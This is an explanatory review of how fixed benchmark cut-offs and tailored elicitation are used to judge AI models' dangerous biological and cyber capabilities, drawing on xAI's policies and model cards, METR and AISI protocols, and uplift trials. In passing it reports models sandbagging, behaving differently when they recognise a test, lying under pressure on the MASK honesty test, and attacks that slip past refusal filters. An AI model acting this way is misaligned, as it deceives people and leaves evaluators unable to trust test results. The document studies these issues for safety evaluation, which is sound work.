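# Fixed Benchmark Thresholds and Tailored Elicitation as Predictors of Dangerous AI Capabilities

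## What is being compared, and against what outcome?

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them, usually before release, for abilities that could help someone cause serious harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. A developer or regulator can judge whether a model is dangerous in broadly two ways. It can set a cut-off on a standard test in advance and treat any model that crosses it as dangerous, or it can build tests around one particular threat, work hard to bring out everything the model can do, and ask specialists what the results mean. The cut-off is cheap, quick and easy for outsiders to check. The tailored approach takes much longer and costs more, but it seems to come closer to the real danger. It is an open question which of the two better predicts real-world harm.

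Fixed thresholds and tailored elicitation can disagree about the same model. One standard test, the Virology Capabilities Test, is a quiz about practical laboratory work with viruses. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, give the leading model's score as 43.8 percent, against 22.1 percent for virologists who answered questions in their own specialities. That model was OpenAI's o3, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, put it ahead of 94 percent of the experts. Another developer, xAI (2025), gave 15 percent on this quiz as an example of a cut-off in a draft safety policy. A rule with that cut-off would flag o3. The draft left the real number for later, and xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) has since followed it.

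Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, instead measured what people could do with such models. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 novices worked in a laboratory on tasks that together model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could consult o3 and other leading models, and the rest had only the internet. The core tasks were completed by 5.2 percent of the group with models and 6.6 percent of the internet-only group. The novices could switch between models from three companies, so the result can't be attributed to o3 alone, and only nine people finished, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Still, this evidence alone would not have shown that o3 was dangerous.

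### The main terms

A *benchmark* is a standard set of tasks given to every model in the same way and scored by a single rule. The virology quiz is one example. The model has to pick out every true statement from a list, which is partly why even experts score so low. A *fixed threshold* is a cut-off on a benchmark or checklist, plus an action to take if a model crosses it, such as holding back the release. Both the cut-off and the action must be set before the result is known.

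*Elicitation* means bringing out a model's full ability. Testers write better prompts, give the model tools, train it further on relevant material (fine-tuning) or allow it more computing time per task. The *elicitation gap* is the difference this makes to a score. A *tailored suite* is a set of tests for one threat. Testers run it with serious elicitation, and experts often interpret the results.

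*Uplift* is how much better people do at a task with the model than with the other resources they already have. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, express it as a ratio:

U = performance of people with the model ÷ performance of people without it

A ratio of 1 means the model gives no help, and a ratio of 5 means a fivefold improvement. If people without the model never succeed, the ratio becomes infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as the sign of a new capability. In a small trial, a single participant who succeeds by luck with the model could produce that result.

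A *risk model* breaks a path to harm into steps, assigns each a frequency, probability or cost, and combines them into an overall estimate. *Predictive validity* is how well a test result forecasts a later outcome that the test did not measure. A quiz can measure a model's knowledge of virology very well and still have poor predictive validity for attacks.

### Gathering evidence and combining it

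The usual comparison between thresholds and tailored suites combines two separate choices. Testers have to choose whether to gather evidence with standard or tailored tests, and someone has to choose whether to reach a verdict from that evidence by a fixed rule or by judgement. Psychologists who study expert judgement make the same distinction. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an overview of current practice by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also treats running tests and analysing their results as separate stages, and places expert judgement in the analysis.

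Either kind of evidence can be combined with either kind of verdict. xAI's example pairs a standard test with a fixed rule. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a developer's assessment of a single model, also uses standard tests, including the virology quiz, but compares the results with those of other models and human experts. The model scored at or below other open models and about the same as the experts. Someone then has to decide which comparison matters, since a model can match experts yet add little to what people can already download.

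A tailored suite can end in a fixed rule. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the usual workflow in developers' safety plans. Testers work out how a system could cause harm, design safer proxy tasks to stand in for the dangerous ones, and try to get the model to do the proxy tasks. If the model succeeds, that triggers an action such as withholding it, with no further judgment needed.

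Anthropic's 2025 decision on Claude Opus 4 relied more on judgement. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company's own trials with novices showed notable uplift in acquiring bioweapons and contributed to a stricter safety designation. According to Bengio and colleagues, Anthropic had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the relevant threshold, but could not rule out that further testing would find some.

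| | A fixed rule decides | People decide |
|---|---|---|
| Standard evidence | xAI's draft: an example cut-off of 15% on the virology quiz | *Code World Model Preparedness Report*: quiz scores beside those of other models and experts |
| Tailored evidence | The workflow that Barnett and Thiergart describe: success on proxy tasks triggers an action | Anthropic on Claude Opus 4: trials with novices, then a decision under doubt |

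If a tailored test suite judged by a panel of experts predicts better than a benchmark with a cut-off, the gain might come from the tests or from the experts. The tests might even have helped a great deal while the experts' judgments lost some of the benefit. To find out, a researcher would have to change one thing at a time, either by comparing a rule with a panel on the same test results or by applying the same rule to a quiz and to a trial.

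### From a test score to damage

A model's test score is several steps removed from actual harm. The first step is the model's ability under full elicitation, which may be much greater than the score reflects. That ability gives some uplift to a real person, who then attempts to cause harm. The attempt may or may not succeed, and a successful one does some amount of damage.

A benchmark run under default settings produces only a score, and even that needs careful interpretation. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes that the virology quiz leaves out explicitly hazardous material. The quiz therefore measures knowledge related to the dangerous kind. The same report gives results only for the questions without images, which excludes 172 of the 279 questions. Two models' "virology scores" may therefore cover different questions and not be comparable.

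Tests with serious elicitation measure at most a model's ability, and only if the elicitation works. Bengio and colleagues mention reports that, by building extra software around some models, outside testers drew out greater cyber ability than pre-release testing had found. They also cite experiments in which models performed below their true ability on tests, which is called *sandbagging* when deliberate.

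A model with a dangerous ability may still refuse to help a person use it. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, separately scores a model's knowledge, its resistance to harmful requests and how harmful its answers are when it does answer. None of these scores determines the others. A model may have hazardous knowledge but refuse to share it, or it may refuse almost every request but give something usable in response to the few it answers.

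Scores also depend on who uses the model. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices with access to several models scored 0.277 on the virology quiz, compared with 0.051 for novices with only the internet and 0.222 for experts. But on a companion test of molecular biology, novices who used models scored 0.253, about half the 0.492 that models scored alone.

Uplift studies measure only uplift, and the result depends heavily on the task. For novices working at a computer, the virology figures from Zhang and colleagues give a U of about 5.4. For novices at a laboratory bench, the trial by Hong and colleagues, with models of the same generation, gives 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Vaccaro and colleagues offer a U of 5 as an example of the smallest effect that should cause concern. The virology estimate is above that level, while the laboratory trial's whole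 interval is below it.

No capability test measures whether someone will attempt an attack, whether it will succeed, or how much damage it will do. Hong and colleagues gave participants an equipped laboratory, did not test whether they could acquire materials, and had them do the steps separately rather than as one continuous project. A real attacker would need a laboratory, the materials, the ability to combine the steps, and the intent to attack. Risk models rely on estimates for attempts, success and damage. Incident reports record actual attempts and damage, but they seldom show how much a model contributed.

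Interpreting a low score also requires different assumptions from interpreting a high one. Testers who call a model safe because it failed a proxy task assume, as Barnett and Thiergart point out, that success at the proxy is necessary for success at the dangerous task. If there is another way to do the dangerous task, failing the proxy is little evidence of safety. The testers must also have thought of all the relevant threats and elicited the model adequately. Calling a model dangerous because it passed assumes that the ability tested is enough, or nearly enough, to carry someone through the remaining steps. The laboratory trial is a reason to doubt that a quiz score is enough.

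### Errors and base rates

A *false negative* is a dangerous model that the test passes as safe, and a *false alarm* is a safe model that it flags as dangerous. How far to trust a flag depends on how often the test makes each error and on the *base rate*, the share of models that are dangerous. There is no established base rate for AI models, so this example uses invented numbers. Suppose 10 models in 1,000 are dangerous, and a test catches nine in ten of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags one in ten of the safe ones.

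| | Dangerous | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | 99 | 108 |
| Passed | 1 | 891 | 892 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Only 9 of the 108 flagged models, about 8 percent, are dangerous. If 200 of the 1,000 models were dangerous, the same test would flag 260 and be right about 180 of them, or 69 percent. The share of flags that are correct can therefore be high for one group of models and low for another, even with the same test. The share of all verdicts that are correct isn't much of a guide either, because with 10 dangerous models, a test that passed every model would be right 990 times in 1,000.

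A test that raises many false alarms may still be a good one. Vaccaro and colleagues hold that in this field a false negative does more harm than a false alarm. Suppose a lower cut-off would catch the tenth dangerous model but raise 200 more false alarms. The change is worthwhile only if a miss does more than 200 times as much harm as a needless restriction. The ratio could well be that high if a miss could lead to a pandemic and a needless restriction only delays a product, but it can't be determined from test results.

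### The missing outcome

To fill in such a table with real models, a researcher would have to know which of them were dangerous. Waiting to see which ones lead to harm is a poor way to find out.

Catastrophes are rare, so a method could be wrong about pandemics for many years before any event revealed the error. Safeguards also change what happens. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers released models with extra protections because they could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. If no attack follows, its absence won't show whether the alarm was false or the protections worked.

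When harm does occur, it is hard to trace to a model. Threat reports document the use of AI in several kinds of cyberattack, but Bengio and colleagues caution that a rise in attacks could reflect either help from AI or better detection. Attackers can also run openly available models on their own machines, where no one else can see how they use them. Researchers study harmless stand-ins because testing AI assistance with actual weapons might break national security laws or the Biological Weapons Convention. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) accordingly says that mapping test results to real-world harm remains difficult.

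The evidence is mostly indirect. No study appears to have applied a fixed threshold and a tailored suite to the same models and checked both against harm that later occurred. Researchers instead use outcomes that precede harm, testing whether a benchmark score predicts elicited ability, or whether either predicts uplift.

Vaccaro and colleagues propose that before anyone uses a safe proxy task to draw conclusions about a dangerous one, the proxy should predict performance on similar tasks with an out-of-sample R² above 0.25. This means that it accounts for more than a quarter of the variation in results that the researchers did not use to fit the prediction. The threshold is modest, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.5. They also suggest estimating a new model's uplift from its scores on several public benchmarks, and keeping human trials for spot checks and worrying forecasts. If these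 estimates proved accurate, developers could predict uplift with fewer human trials, but they still would not have measured how often people attempt attacks, how often those attacks succeed, or how much damage they do.

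## How do fixed thresholds work in developers' policies and in law?

Setting a fixed threshold means deciding which test to run, what score is too high, which version of the model to test, and what to do if the model exceeds the threshold. For the version, testers can either remove the model's safeguards to measure what it is able to do, or keep the refusals and filters that customers will encounter to measure what the product gives out. The same model might score 60 percent on the virology quiz without safeguards and close to zero with them, so it would exceed a 15 percent cut-off only if tested without safeguards.

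xAI, which makes the Grok models, is the most useful case to study because it put numbers in its policy and then published results that outsiders could hold against them. Few developers have done so. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared twelve companies' safety policies, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) picks out only xAI and Magic, a company that builds coding models, for relying heavily on quantitative benchmarks.

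### xAI's ceilings

In its February 2025 draft, xAI gave example ceilings for six tests of dangerous knowledge or skill. WMDP is a multiple-choice quiz on knowledge closely related to hazardous knowledge, with separate sections on biology and cybersecurity. ProtocolQA and BioLP-bench test whether a model can find or repair errors in laboratory protocols, and Cybench is a set of 40 hacking challenges. The last column of the table shows Grok 4's scores with its safeguards removed. These scores come from later model cards, the summaries of test results that a developer publishes for each model.

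| Test | Example ceiling | Comparison score in the draft | Grok 4, no safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 15% | experts 22.1%, best model 35.4% | 60% (text questions only) |
| WMDP, biology | 65% | GPT-4 82.2% | 87% |
| ProtocolQA | 50% | experts 79% | 76% |
| BioLP-bench | 20% | experts 38.4% | 47% |
| Cybench | 30% | best model 35% | 43% |
| WMDP, cybersecurity | 50% | GPT-4 55.3% | 79% |

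Every ceiling is lower than a score that human experts or an existing model had already reached. If the ceilings were limits on a model's ability, they would have ruled out GPT-4, which had been on sale for nearly two years. They make more sense as limits on the finished product. The draft does not quite say this, but it calls safeguards adequate "only if Grok's performance on the relevant benchmarks is within stated thresholds".

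A product can stay under such a ceiling by refusing to answer. A regulator can then learn something useful from the score about ordinary customers, but very little about a user who gets around the refusals or a thief who copies the model and removes them. ProtocolQA is also about common laboratory protocols, so a product held below 50 percent would have to withhold routine help from ordinary biologists.

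xAI (2025) dropped all six ceilings from the version it published on 20 August. It went on using most of the same tests, with no score attached, and set two new limits on release. The model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, from a private set that xAI built with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. It must also lie on fewer than half the questions in a public test called MASK, a figure that the draft had already floated. Both limits describe how the product behaves, and neither measures the ability underneath.

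The 1-in-20 limit is looser than it sounds if users are persistent. Suppose that each rewording of a forbidden question had an independent 5 percent chance of getting an answer. Someone who tried 20 versions would then succeed at least once with probability

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

Real attempts aren't independent. A model might always refuse 19 questions and always answer the twentieth, and then rewording the 19 would not help. An average rate can't distinguish this model from one that answers any question one time in 20. The policy also does not specify whether the limit applies to users who are trying to defeat the safeguards.

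MASK puts the same question to a model twice, once in a setting that rewards lying and once in a neutral one, and checks whether the answers agree. xAI treats the result as a sign of whether people might lose control of a model. The connection is weak, because a model that lies when its instructions push it to is still doing roughly what someone told it to do, whereas the fear about loss of control is that models will pursue aims nobody gave them. Such a model could answer honestly whenever it recognised a test, and xAI concedes that models may behave differently when they recognise one. The cut-off is also lenient. A model that lied on 499 of the 1,000 questions would pass even if it evaded the other 501, because xAI counts an answer as a lie only when the model has a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it.

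### What the model cards reported

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, according to *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025). xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) followed on 20 August, the same date as the new policy. It reports a MASK dishonesty rate of 43 percent, which is within the policy's limit. Whether Grok 4 met the other limit is harder to tell, because the card gives no rate for the restricted biology and chemistry questions that the policy names. The card does report that Grok 4 answered almost none of several thousand harmful requests, but those requests cover crime in general.

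Six days later, xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9 percent, far over the limit. The card acknowledged that this was worse than Grok 4's rate but did not mention the limit. It argued that the result was of little concern because the model was meant for coding and xAI didn't expect it to be widely used as a general assistant, though it also said that people could use the model for general chat. The policy had a loophole that let xAI release a model if the expected benefits outweighed the risk a benchmark had identified, but the card didn't invoke it. xAI did not take the action that makes up the fourth part of the threshold.

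According to the card, xAI suspects that its safety training, which was meant to make refusals more precise, contributed to the model's high score, which exceeded the honesty limit. The training taught the model to answer every request that showed no clear criminal intent, and a request to mislead someone often shows none.

Whether the next model met the threshold depended on its settings. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) reports a dishonesty rate of 47 percent when the model reasons before answering and 63 percent when it doesn't, and customers could use it either way. xAI's policy said that it instructed its models not to deceive, but the instructions it shipped with Grok 4 Fast didn't explicitly mention deception. When testers added two or three sentences about truthfulness, the rates fell to 21 and 54 percent. Two of the four rates are below the threshold and two are above it, and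 the policy doesn't specify which one counts.

xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), from November, gives 49 percent with reasoning and 46 percent without. Both pass, but a test of 1,000 questions has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points near the middle of the scale, so a score of 49 is compatible with a true rate slightly above 50. This card also has the first figures that bear on the 1-in-20 limit. The filter that screens incoming questions missed 3 percent of restricted biology requests, and 20 percent when the request came with an attack designed to slip past it. The first figure is within the limit and the second is four times over. A missed request is not yet an answer, since the model can still refuse, so the comparison is rough.

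xAI also disclosed a mistake in the November card. It had described its earlier refusal tests as covering several languages, when in fact it had scored only the English prompts. With all the languages included, Grok 4.1 answered 5 to 7 percent of harmful requests, where the earlier cards had reported almost none.

xAI (2025) kept both limits when it revised the policy on 30 December to comply with a new Californian law. It adopted the law's definition of a catastrophe, which starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The August version had focused on more than 100 deaths or the same sum. The revision also promised to review benchmark results, such as WMDP scores, before release, but it set no ceiling for WMDP or any other test of ability.

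In June 2026 xAI removed both limits from its framework, which now names no benchmark (xAI, 2026), so outsiders no longer have a figure to check. xAI instead commits to weighing each risk against "risk tiers", leaving a safety margin, and reaching "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence", which may include trials of how much a model helps people. The company must still find the risk acceptable before it releases a model. That finding must now cover every risk the company identifies, whereas the two limits covered only restricted answers and lying.

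### Thresholds in words

Most developers never had a numerical threshold. Nine of the twelve policies that METR compared set capability thresholds, and most define them by what a model would enable someone to do. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology if it can give meaningful help that lets a novice create a known biological threat. A company can set this wording in advance, as it would a number, but people still have to decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. Microsoft argues, in a passage that METR reproduces, that qualitative thresholds leave room for differences between models and contexts while the science of risk assessment is young.

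Anthropic has moved further from automatic triggers. Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy required the company to adopt matching safeguards when a model reached a capability threshold. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, is a complete rewrite organised around risk reports, in which the company assesses the dangers, and roadmaps for safety work. It also dropped the pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A risk report can draw on far more evidence than a quiz score, but it leaves the company more freedom to decide what the evidence requires.

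### Thresholds that trigger more testing

A cut-off does not have to settle whether a model is dangerous. It can settle whether anyone needs to look closely. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies whose models trail the leaders, works this way. A model counts as safe to develop and release, as far as catastrophic risk is concerned, if it meets three conditions:

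- It scores below a "general capability threshold" on every one of a set of ordinary benchmarks in knowledge, mathematics and programming.
- It scores below "pre-hazard thresholds" on cheap tests related to biological weapons, hacking and AI research.
- It has had no special training on chemical or biological data.

If any condition fails, the company must begin intensive testing, including fine-tuning and other serious elicitation, and adopt protections that match the results. METR leaves the threshold scores blank for each company to fill in and advises setting them well below the scores of human experts and the leading models of early 2024.

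The general capability threshold assumes that a model worse at everything than models already in public use probably isn't much more dangerous than they are. This argument depends on danger rising with general ability, but it doesn't require a mathematics benchmark to measure anything about weapons. The condition on biological data covers one case where danger may not track general ability, since a specialised model could be poor at mathematics and very good at designing proteins. METR calls simple benchmarks "only an approximate proxy for risky capabilities". A false alarm does less harm under this scheme than under xAI's, because it leads to more tests rather than a cancelled release. A false negative is equally serious under both, because nobody tests the model further.

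Magic's policy has a similar structure. A score on a coding benchmark triggers fuller work on dangerous abilities, and the company commits to developing detailed tests for hacking, automated AI research, self-replication and possibly biological weapons before it releases frontier coding models. A coding score is plausibly connected to hacking and automated AI research, but its relevance to biological weapons depends on the assumption that abilities rise together.

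### Cut-offs in law

Legislators have mostly based thresholds on training computation rather than benchmark scores. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and reduce any systemic risks, although it can try to rebut the presumption. California's Senate Bill 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. President Biden's 2023 executive order also set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations, lowered to 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

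Computation has practical advantages as a trigger. A developer can estimate it before training begins, when there is no model to test. No one has to choose prompts or settings, and a model can't lower the figure by underperforming on purpose. But computation is a less direct measure of danger than a quiz, because it measures the effort that went into training rather than what the model can do. In explaining its security measures, xAI notes that outsiders can copy advanced abilities from a model's written reasoning with far less computation than training the original took. Such a copy could fall below the legal threshold and still be nearly as capable. The two laws' thresholds also differ by a factor of ten, so a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would fall under the European presumption but not the Californian statute.

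Both laws use the computation figure to determine which developers have to assess danger, not to declare a model dangerous. The developers then write their own thresholds. California requires large developers to define the thresholds they use to identify whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". The EU's code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act, asks for measurable risk tiers based on capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached. xAI's two numerical limits of 2025 would not fit this requirement well, because they concerned answers and honesty rather than capabilities. Its framework of June 2026 uses the code's language of tiers but does not publish their definitions.

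### What a fixed number offers

The usual argument for fixed thresholds is that a company should commit to one before it knows the result, because once a model is finished and competitors are close, it can explain away almost any score. xAI's record supports this concern but casts doubt on fixed thresholds as the solution. The company explained away its score despite having a threshold, and it had withdrawn the threshold within a year. Such a commitment binds a developer only if someone else can enforce it.

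Outside checking has worked better. Anyone with the policy and the model card for Grok Code Fast 1 could see that the reported 71.9 was above the threshold of 50, a check that would have been impossible if the policy had relied on an "overall judgment". Published numbers also expose smaller errors. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) states that the model does worse than humans on a test of genetic cloning, but its table gives the model 67 percent and the humans 60. The previous card contains a very similar sentence, which was true of the results there. However, outsiders cannot check any score xAI reports on SecureBio's restricted questions, because those questions are private.

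Fixed tests are also quick to repeat. xAI ran largely the same tests on five models in under eight months, whereas the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues took weeks to assess models that were already on the market. Repeating the same tests makes it possible to compare models. The results below, in percent, are for models tested without safeguards.

| Model | Virology quiz | WMDP, biology | Cybench | WMDP, cybersecurity |
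|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 60 | 87 | 43 | 79 |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 28.7 | 72.0 | 22.5 | 62.1 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 54.5 | 85.2 | 30.0 | 81.4 |
| Grok 4.1 | 61 | 87 | 39 | 84 |
| Grok 4.20 | 54 | 91 | 53 | 91 |

Grok Code Fast 1 is the weakest of the five on every test. Finer comparisons are less certain. Grok 4.20 seems weaker than Grok 4 in virology, but the card for Grok 4.20 lists Grok 4 at 55 percent instead of the earlier 60, probably because the earlier cards used only the questions without images and the later one mentions no such restriction. Comparing the two models' scores from separate cards gives a decline of six points, while the Grok 4.20 card alone gives a decline of about one.

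The table also shows how much the choice of test matters. If a regulator applied the draft's example ceilings to these scores as limits on ability, Grok Code Fast 1 would pass on Cybench, at 22.5 percent against a ceiling of 30, but fail on the cybersecurity section of WMDP, at 62.1 against 50. Cybench tests whether a model can carry out attacks and WMDP tests what it knows about them, so the two results don't contradict each other. But the regulator would need a reason to treat one as the better sign of danger, and the ceilings and scores don't provide one. Separate evidence is needed to show whether such scores predict what people can do in a laboratory or on a real network.

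### When the test itself goes wrong

A cut-off is only as stable as the test it is based on. *Contamination* occurs when test questions or answers get into a model's training data, so the model can succeed from memory. Faulty questions cause correct answers to be marked wrong. When a test is saturated, all the leading models score near the top of the scale.

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 programming problems taken from real software projects, has suffered from the first two. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that the benchmark was no longer useful as a measure of coding ability. OpenAI had found that leading models saw some of the problems in training. It also audited 138 problems that models often failed, and at least 59.4 percent of these had tests that reject correct solutions. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, now rates the benchmark "Flawed" on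 its page *SWE-bench Verified* (2026).

If a high score means danger, contamination produces false alarms by raising scores, while faulty problems can hide a dangerous model by lowering them. OpenAI identified about 82 bad problems, or 16 percent of the whole set, after auditing little more than a quarter of it. Even a perfect programmer might therefore have been unable to reach a cut-off of 90 percent, and a policy that relied on that cut-off might never have triggered a warning. Errors of this size matter less when the cut-off is far from the scores that models get, which is one argument for leaving a margin.

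On a benchmark such as MASK, where a lower score is better, training on the test makes a model look safer than it is. xAI trains its models to be honest and then measures their honesty with MASK. Even if the training data contains no test questions, a developer that works to lower one score may improve the score more than the behaviour it is meant to measure.

Fixing a bad test is sensible, but a limit of 50 percent on the repaired test is different from 50 percent on the original, so someone has to work out the equivalent. The Grok 4.20 card reports a dishonesty rate of 27 percent, which appears to be a large improvement but was measured on a modified version of MASK. It gives no figure for the version of the product in which several copies of the model work together, because the test interferes with their instructions. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card*, issued under the company's newer name,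 lists a test called "MASK-Rectified", and xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) corrected its MASK result five days after publication.

Saturation is a smaller problem when a benchmark is used as a cut-off than when it is used to rank models. A test on which every leading model scores about 90 percent can't rank them, but it can still show that they all score above 65 percent, and if danger really began at 65 percent, it would be correct to flag them all. But once every new model is flagged, developers look for another way to decide. For hacking, xAI compared its model with those of its competitors. Grok 4.20 scored 53 percent on Cybench, well above the 30 percent that the company had once suggested as a ceiling, and xAI concluded that the model did not substantially increase the risk because it did not exceed the best models available. This is a reasonable way to judge what one more model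 adds. As a general rule, it sets no limit on capability, because developers who are level with each other can all improve together without any of them exceeding the others.

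## What does tailored elicitation add, and how is it done?

Developers choose the set-up that produces the scores in a model card, but someone who wants to misuse the model can choose another. Testers use tailored elicitation to find out beforehand how much difference a different set-up could make.

In 2024 METR published an example of the whole procedure, for AI systems that might cause harm by acting on their own. The AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests leading models, describes its current practice in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*.

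### From a threat to a set of tasks

Testers begin by choosing a threat, and a reassuring result is evidence about that threat only. METR's protocol, for example, covers systems that can carry out harmful work from start to finish without waiting for people, including a stolen model that a criminal directs. METR warns that the protocol would not catch models that could contribute to a pandemic by giving advice.

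Testers also need to decide whose misuse they are trying to imitate. AISI notes that malicious users differ in their skill at elicitation, their knowledge of the subject and the computing power they can afford. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, suggests checking that the test team is at least as capable as the people it stands in for. A hundred full-time contractors would probably outdo all the likely lone terrorists put together, but no team could outdo everyone who will ever work on a model that anyone can download.

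The testers then break the threat into steps and look for the hard ones, because a model that can't do a necessary step can't finish the job alone. METR gives the example of an AI system that acquires, pays for and maintains its own computer chips. The tasks in METR's suite are graded by how long they take a person. Setting up a convincing phishing site takes one to four hours. At the top level, which takes 64 to 256 hours, the model has to find a weakness in a network, write a worm that exploits it and turn the network into a botnet. The easy tasks also serve as a check, because a model that passes hard tasks but fails easy ones may have run into a fault in the test.

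METR's protocol turns the results into one number. Level 0 holds tasks of 1 to 4 minutes, level 1 tasks of 4 to about 16 minutes, and so on, with each level four times as long as the one before. Testers average the success rates within each level, add up the averages to get L, and convert the sum into hours:

H = 4^L ÷ 60

Suppose a model succeeds on 100, 94, 80, 50 and 10 percent of tasks at the five lowest levels and on none at higher levels. These rates sum to 3.34, which gives a horizon of about 1.7 hours. METR suggested, as a very conservative bound, that a model scoring below one hour was unlikely to pose more than a 0.1 percent risk of catastrophe. This bound is a fixed threshold on a tailored suite, and METR had not checked by experiment whether the scale tracked danger. Leading models have since exceeded it. On a related measure, the length of task that a model completes half the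 time, METR put OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes.

### Bringing out the ability

Testers usually want a "helpful-only" version of the model, which the developer has trained to follow instructions without refusing. They then build a *scaffold*, the software around a model that lets it run commands, see the results and try again. AISI's techniques include prompts that split a task into parts, access to a command line or the internet, choosing the best of several answers, and having copies of the model criticise one another.

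AISI cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as training with five to twenty times the computation would. The legal thresholds count only training computation, so a model trained with 2 × 10²⁴ operations is well below the European cut-off of 10²⁵, even though good elicitation might make it perform like a model above it.

Testers use practice tasks to adjust the prompts, the scaffold and sometimes the model's weights. They keep these tasks separate from the scored ones to avoid tuning the model to the test. METR considers elicitation sufficient if another team could not "rapidly and predictably" raise the score. It also requires a computing budget for each task of at least twice what it would cost to pay a person to do it.

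After the test, someone reads the failures. METR asks for this on every run that fell short of full marks, because a bug can look the same as an incapable model. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, describes an extreme case. A quiz called SecEval limited the model to five tokens per answer (a token is a word or part of one), but the service hosting OpenAI's GPT-5.4 accepted no limit below 16. All 2,189 requests returned error messages, and the scoring software searched those messages for the letters A to D and reported an accuracy of 0.3 percent. With a limit of 16 tokens, the model scored 81.4 percent. An attentive tester would have noticed this fault, because even blind guessing would score higher than 0.3 percent, but a fault that cut the score from 80 to 60 percent would be much easier to miss.

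The testers also add a margin, because users may find better methods after release. METR advises adjusting the score to account for several more months of elicitation and, if the developer plans to publish the weights, for fine-tuning by others. Redwood Research points out that a developer who keeps the model on secure servers can instead repeat the tests as methods improve. Repeating the tests is less useful once the weights are published, because the developer can't withdraw the model.

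Experts may then judge whether the tasks resembled the threat and whether the steps the model failed would also stop an attacker. METR tried to keep such subjective judgments to a minimum because it wanted a protocol that testers could fix in advance and outsiders could audit.

### How much elicitation changes a score

The best recent measurements are of the effect of a larger computing budget. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, with far more tokens than usual. The models could summarise their earlier work when it grew too long and submit up to 999 answers to each problem. The gains below are averages across the six models, in points out of 100.

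| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

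The two programming benchmarks gained little because their usual budgets were already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of the same research, starts from 1 million tokens instead and reports a rise of about 25 percent on those benchmarks by 10 million. The size of an elicitation gap therefore depends heavily on the baseline. On HealthBench, by contrast, even about 600 times the usual budget made almost no difference. The mathematics result is uncertain because it comes from 12 problems and the gain varied by about 11 points either way.

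Larger token budgets improved results more on hacking tasks. AISI estimates the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the leading models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. For one recent model, it rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. The longest task in the suite, as AISI described it in May 2026, takes 12 hours, so the 14-hour figure is partly an extrapolation.

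Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones. For models released over the past year, the frontier seems to advance about 60 percent faster when AISI measures it at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. So if evaluators correct scores measured with fewer tokens by adding a fixed amount, an amount that suited last year's models would probably be too small for this year's.

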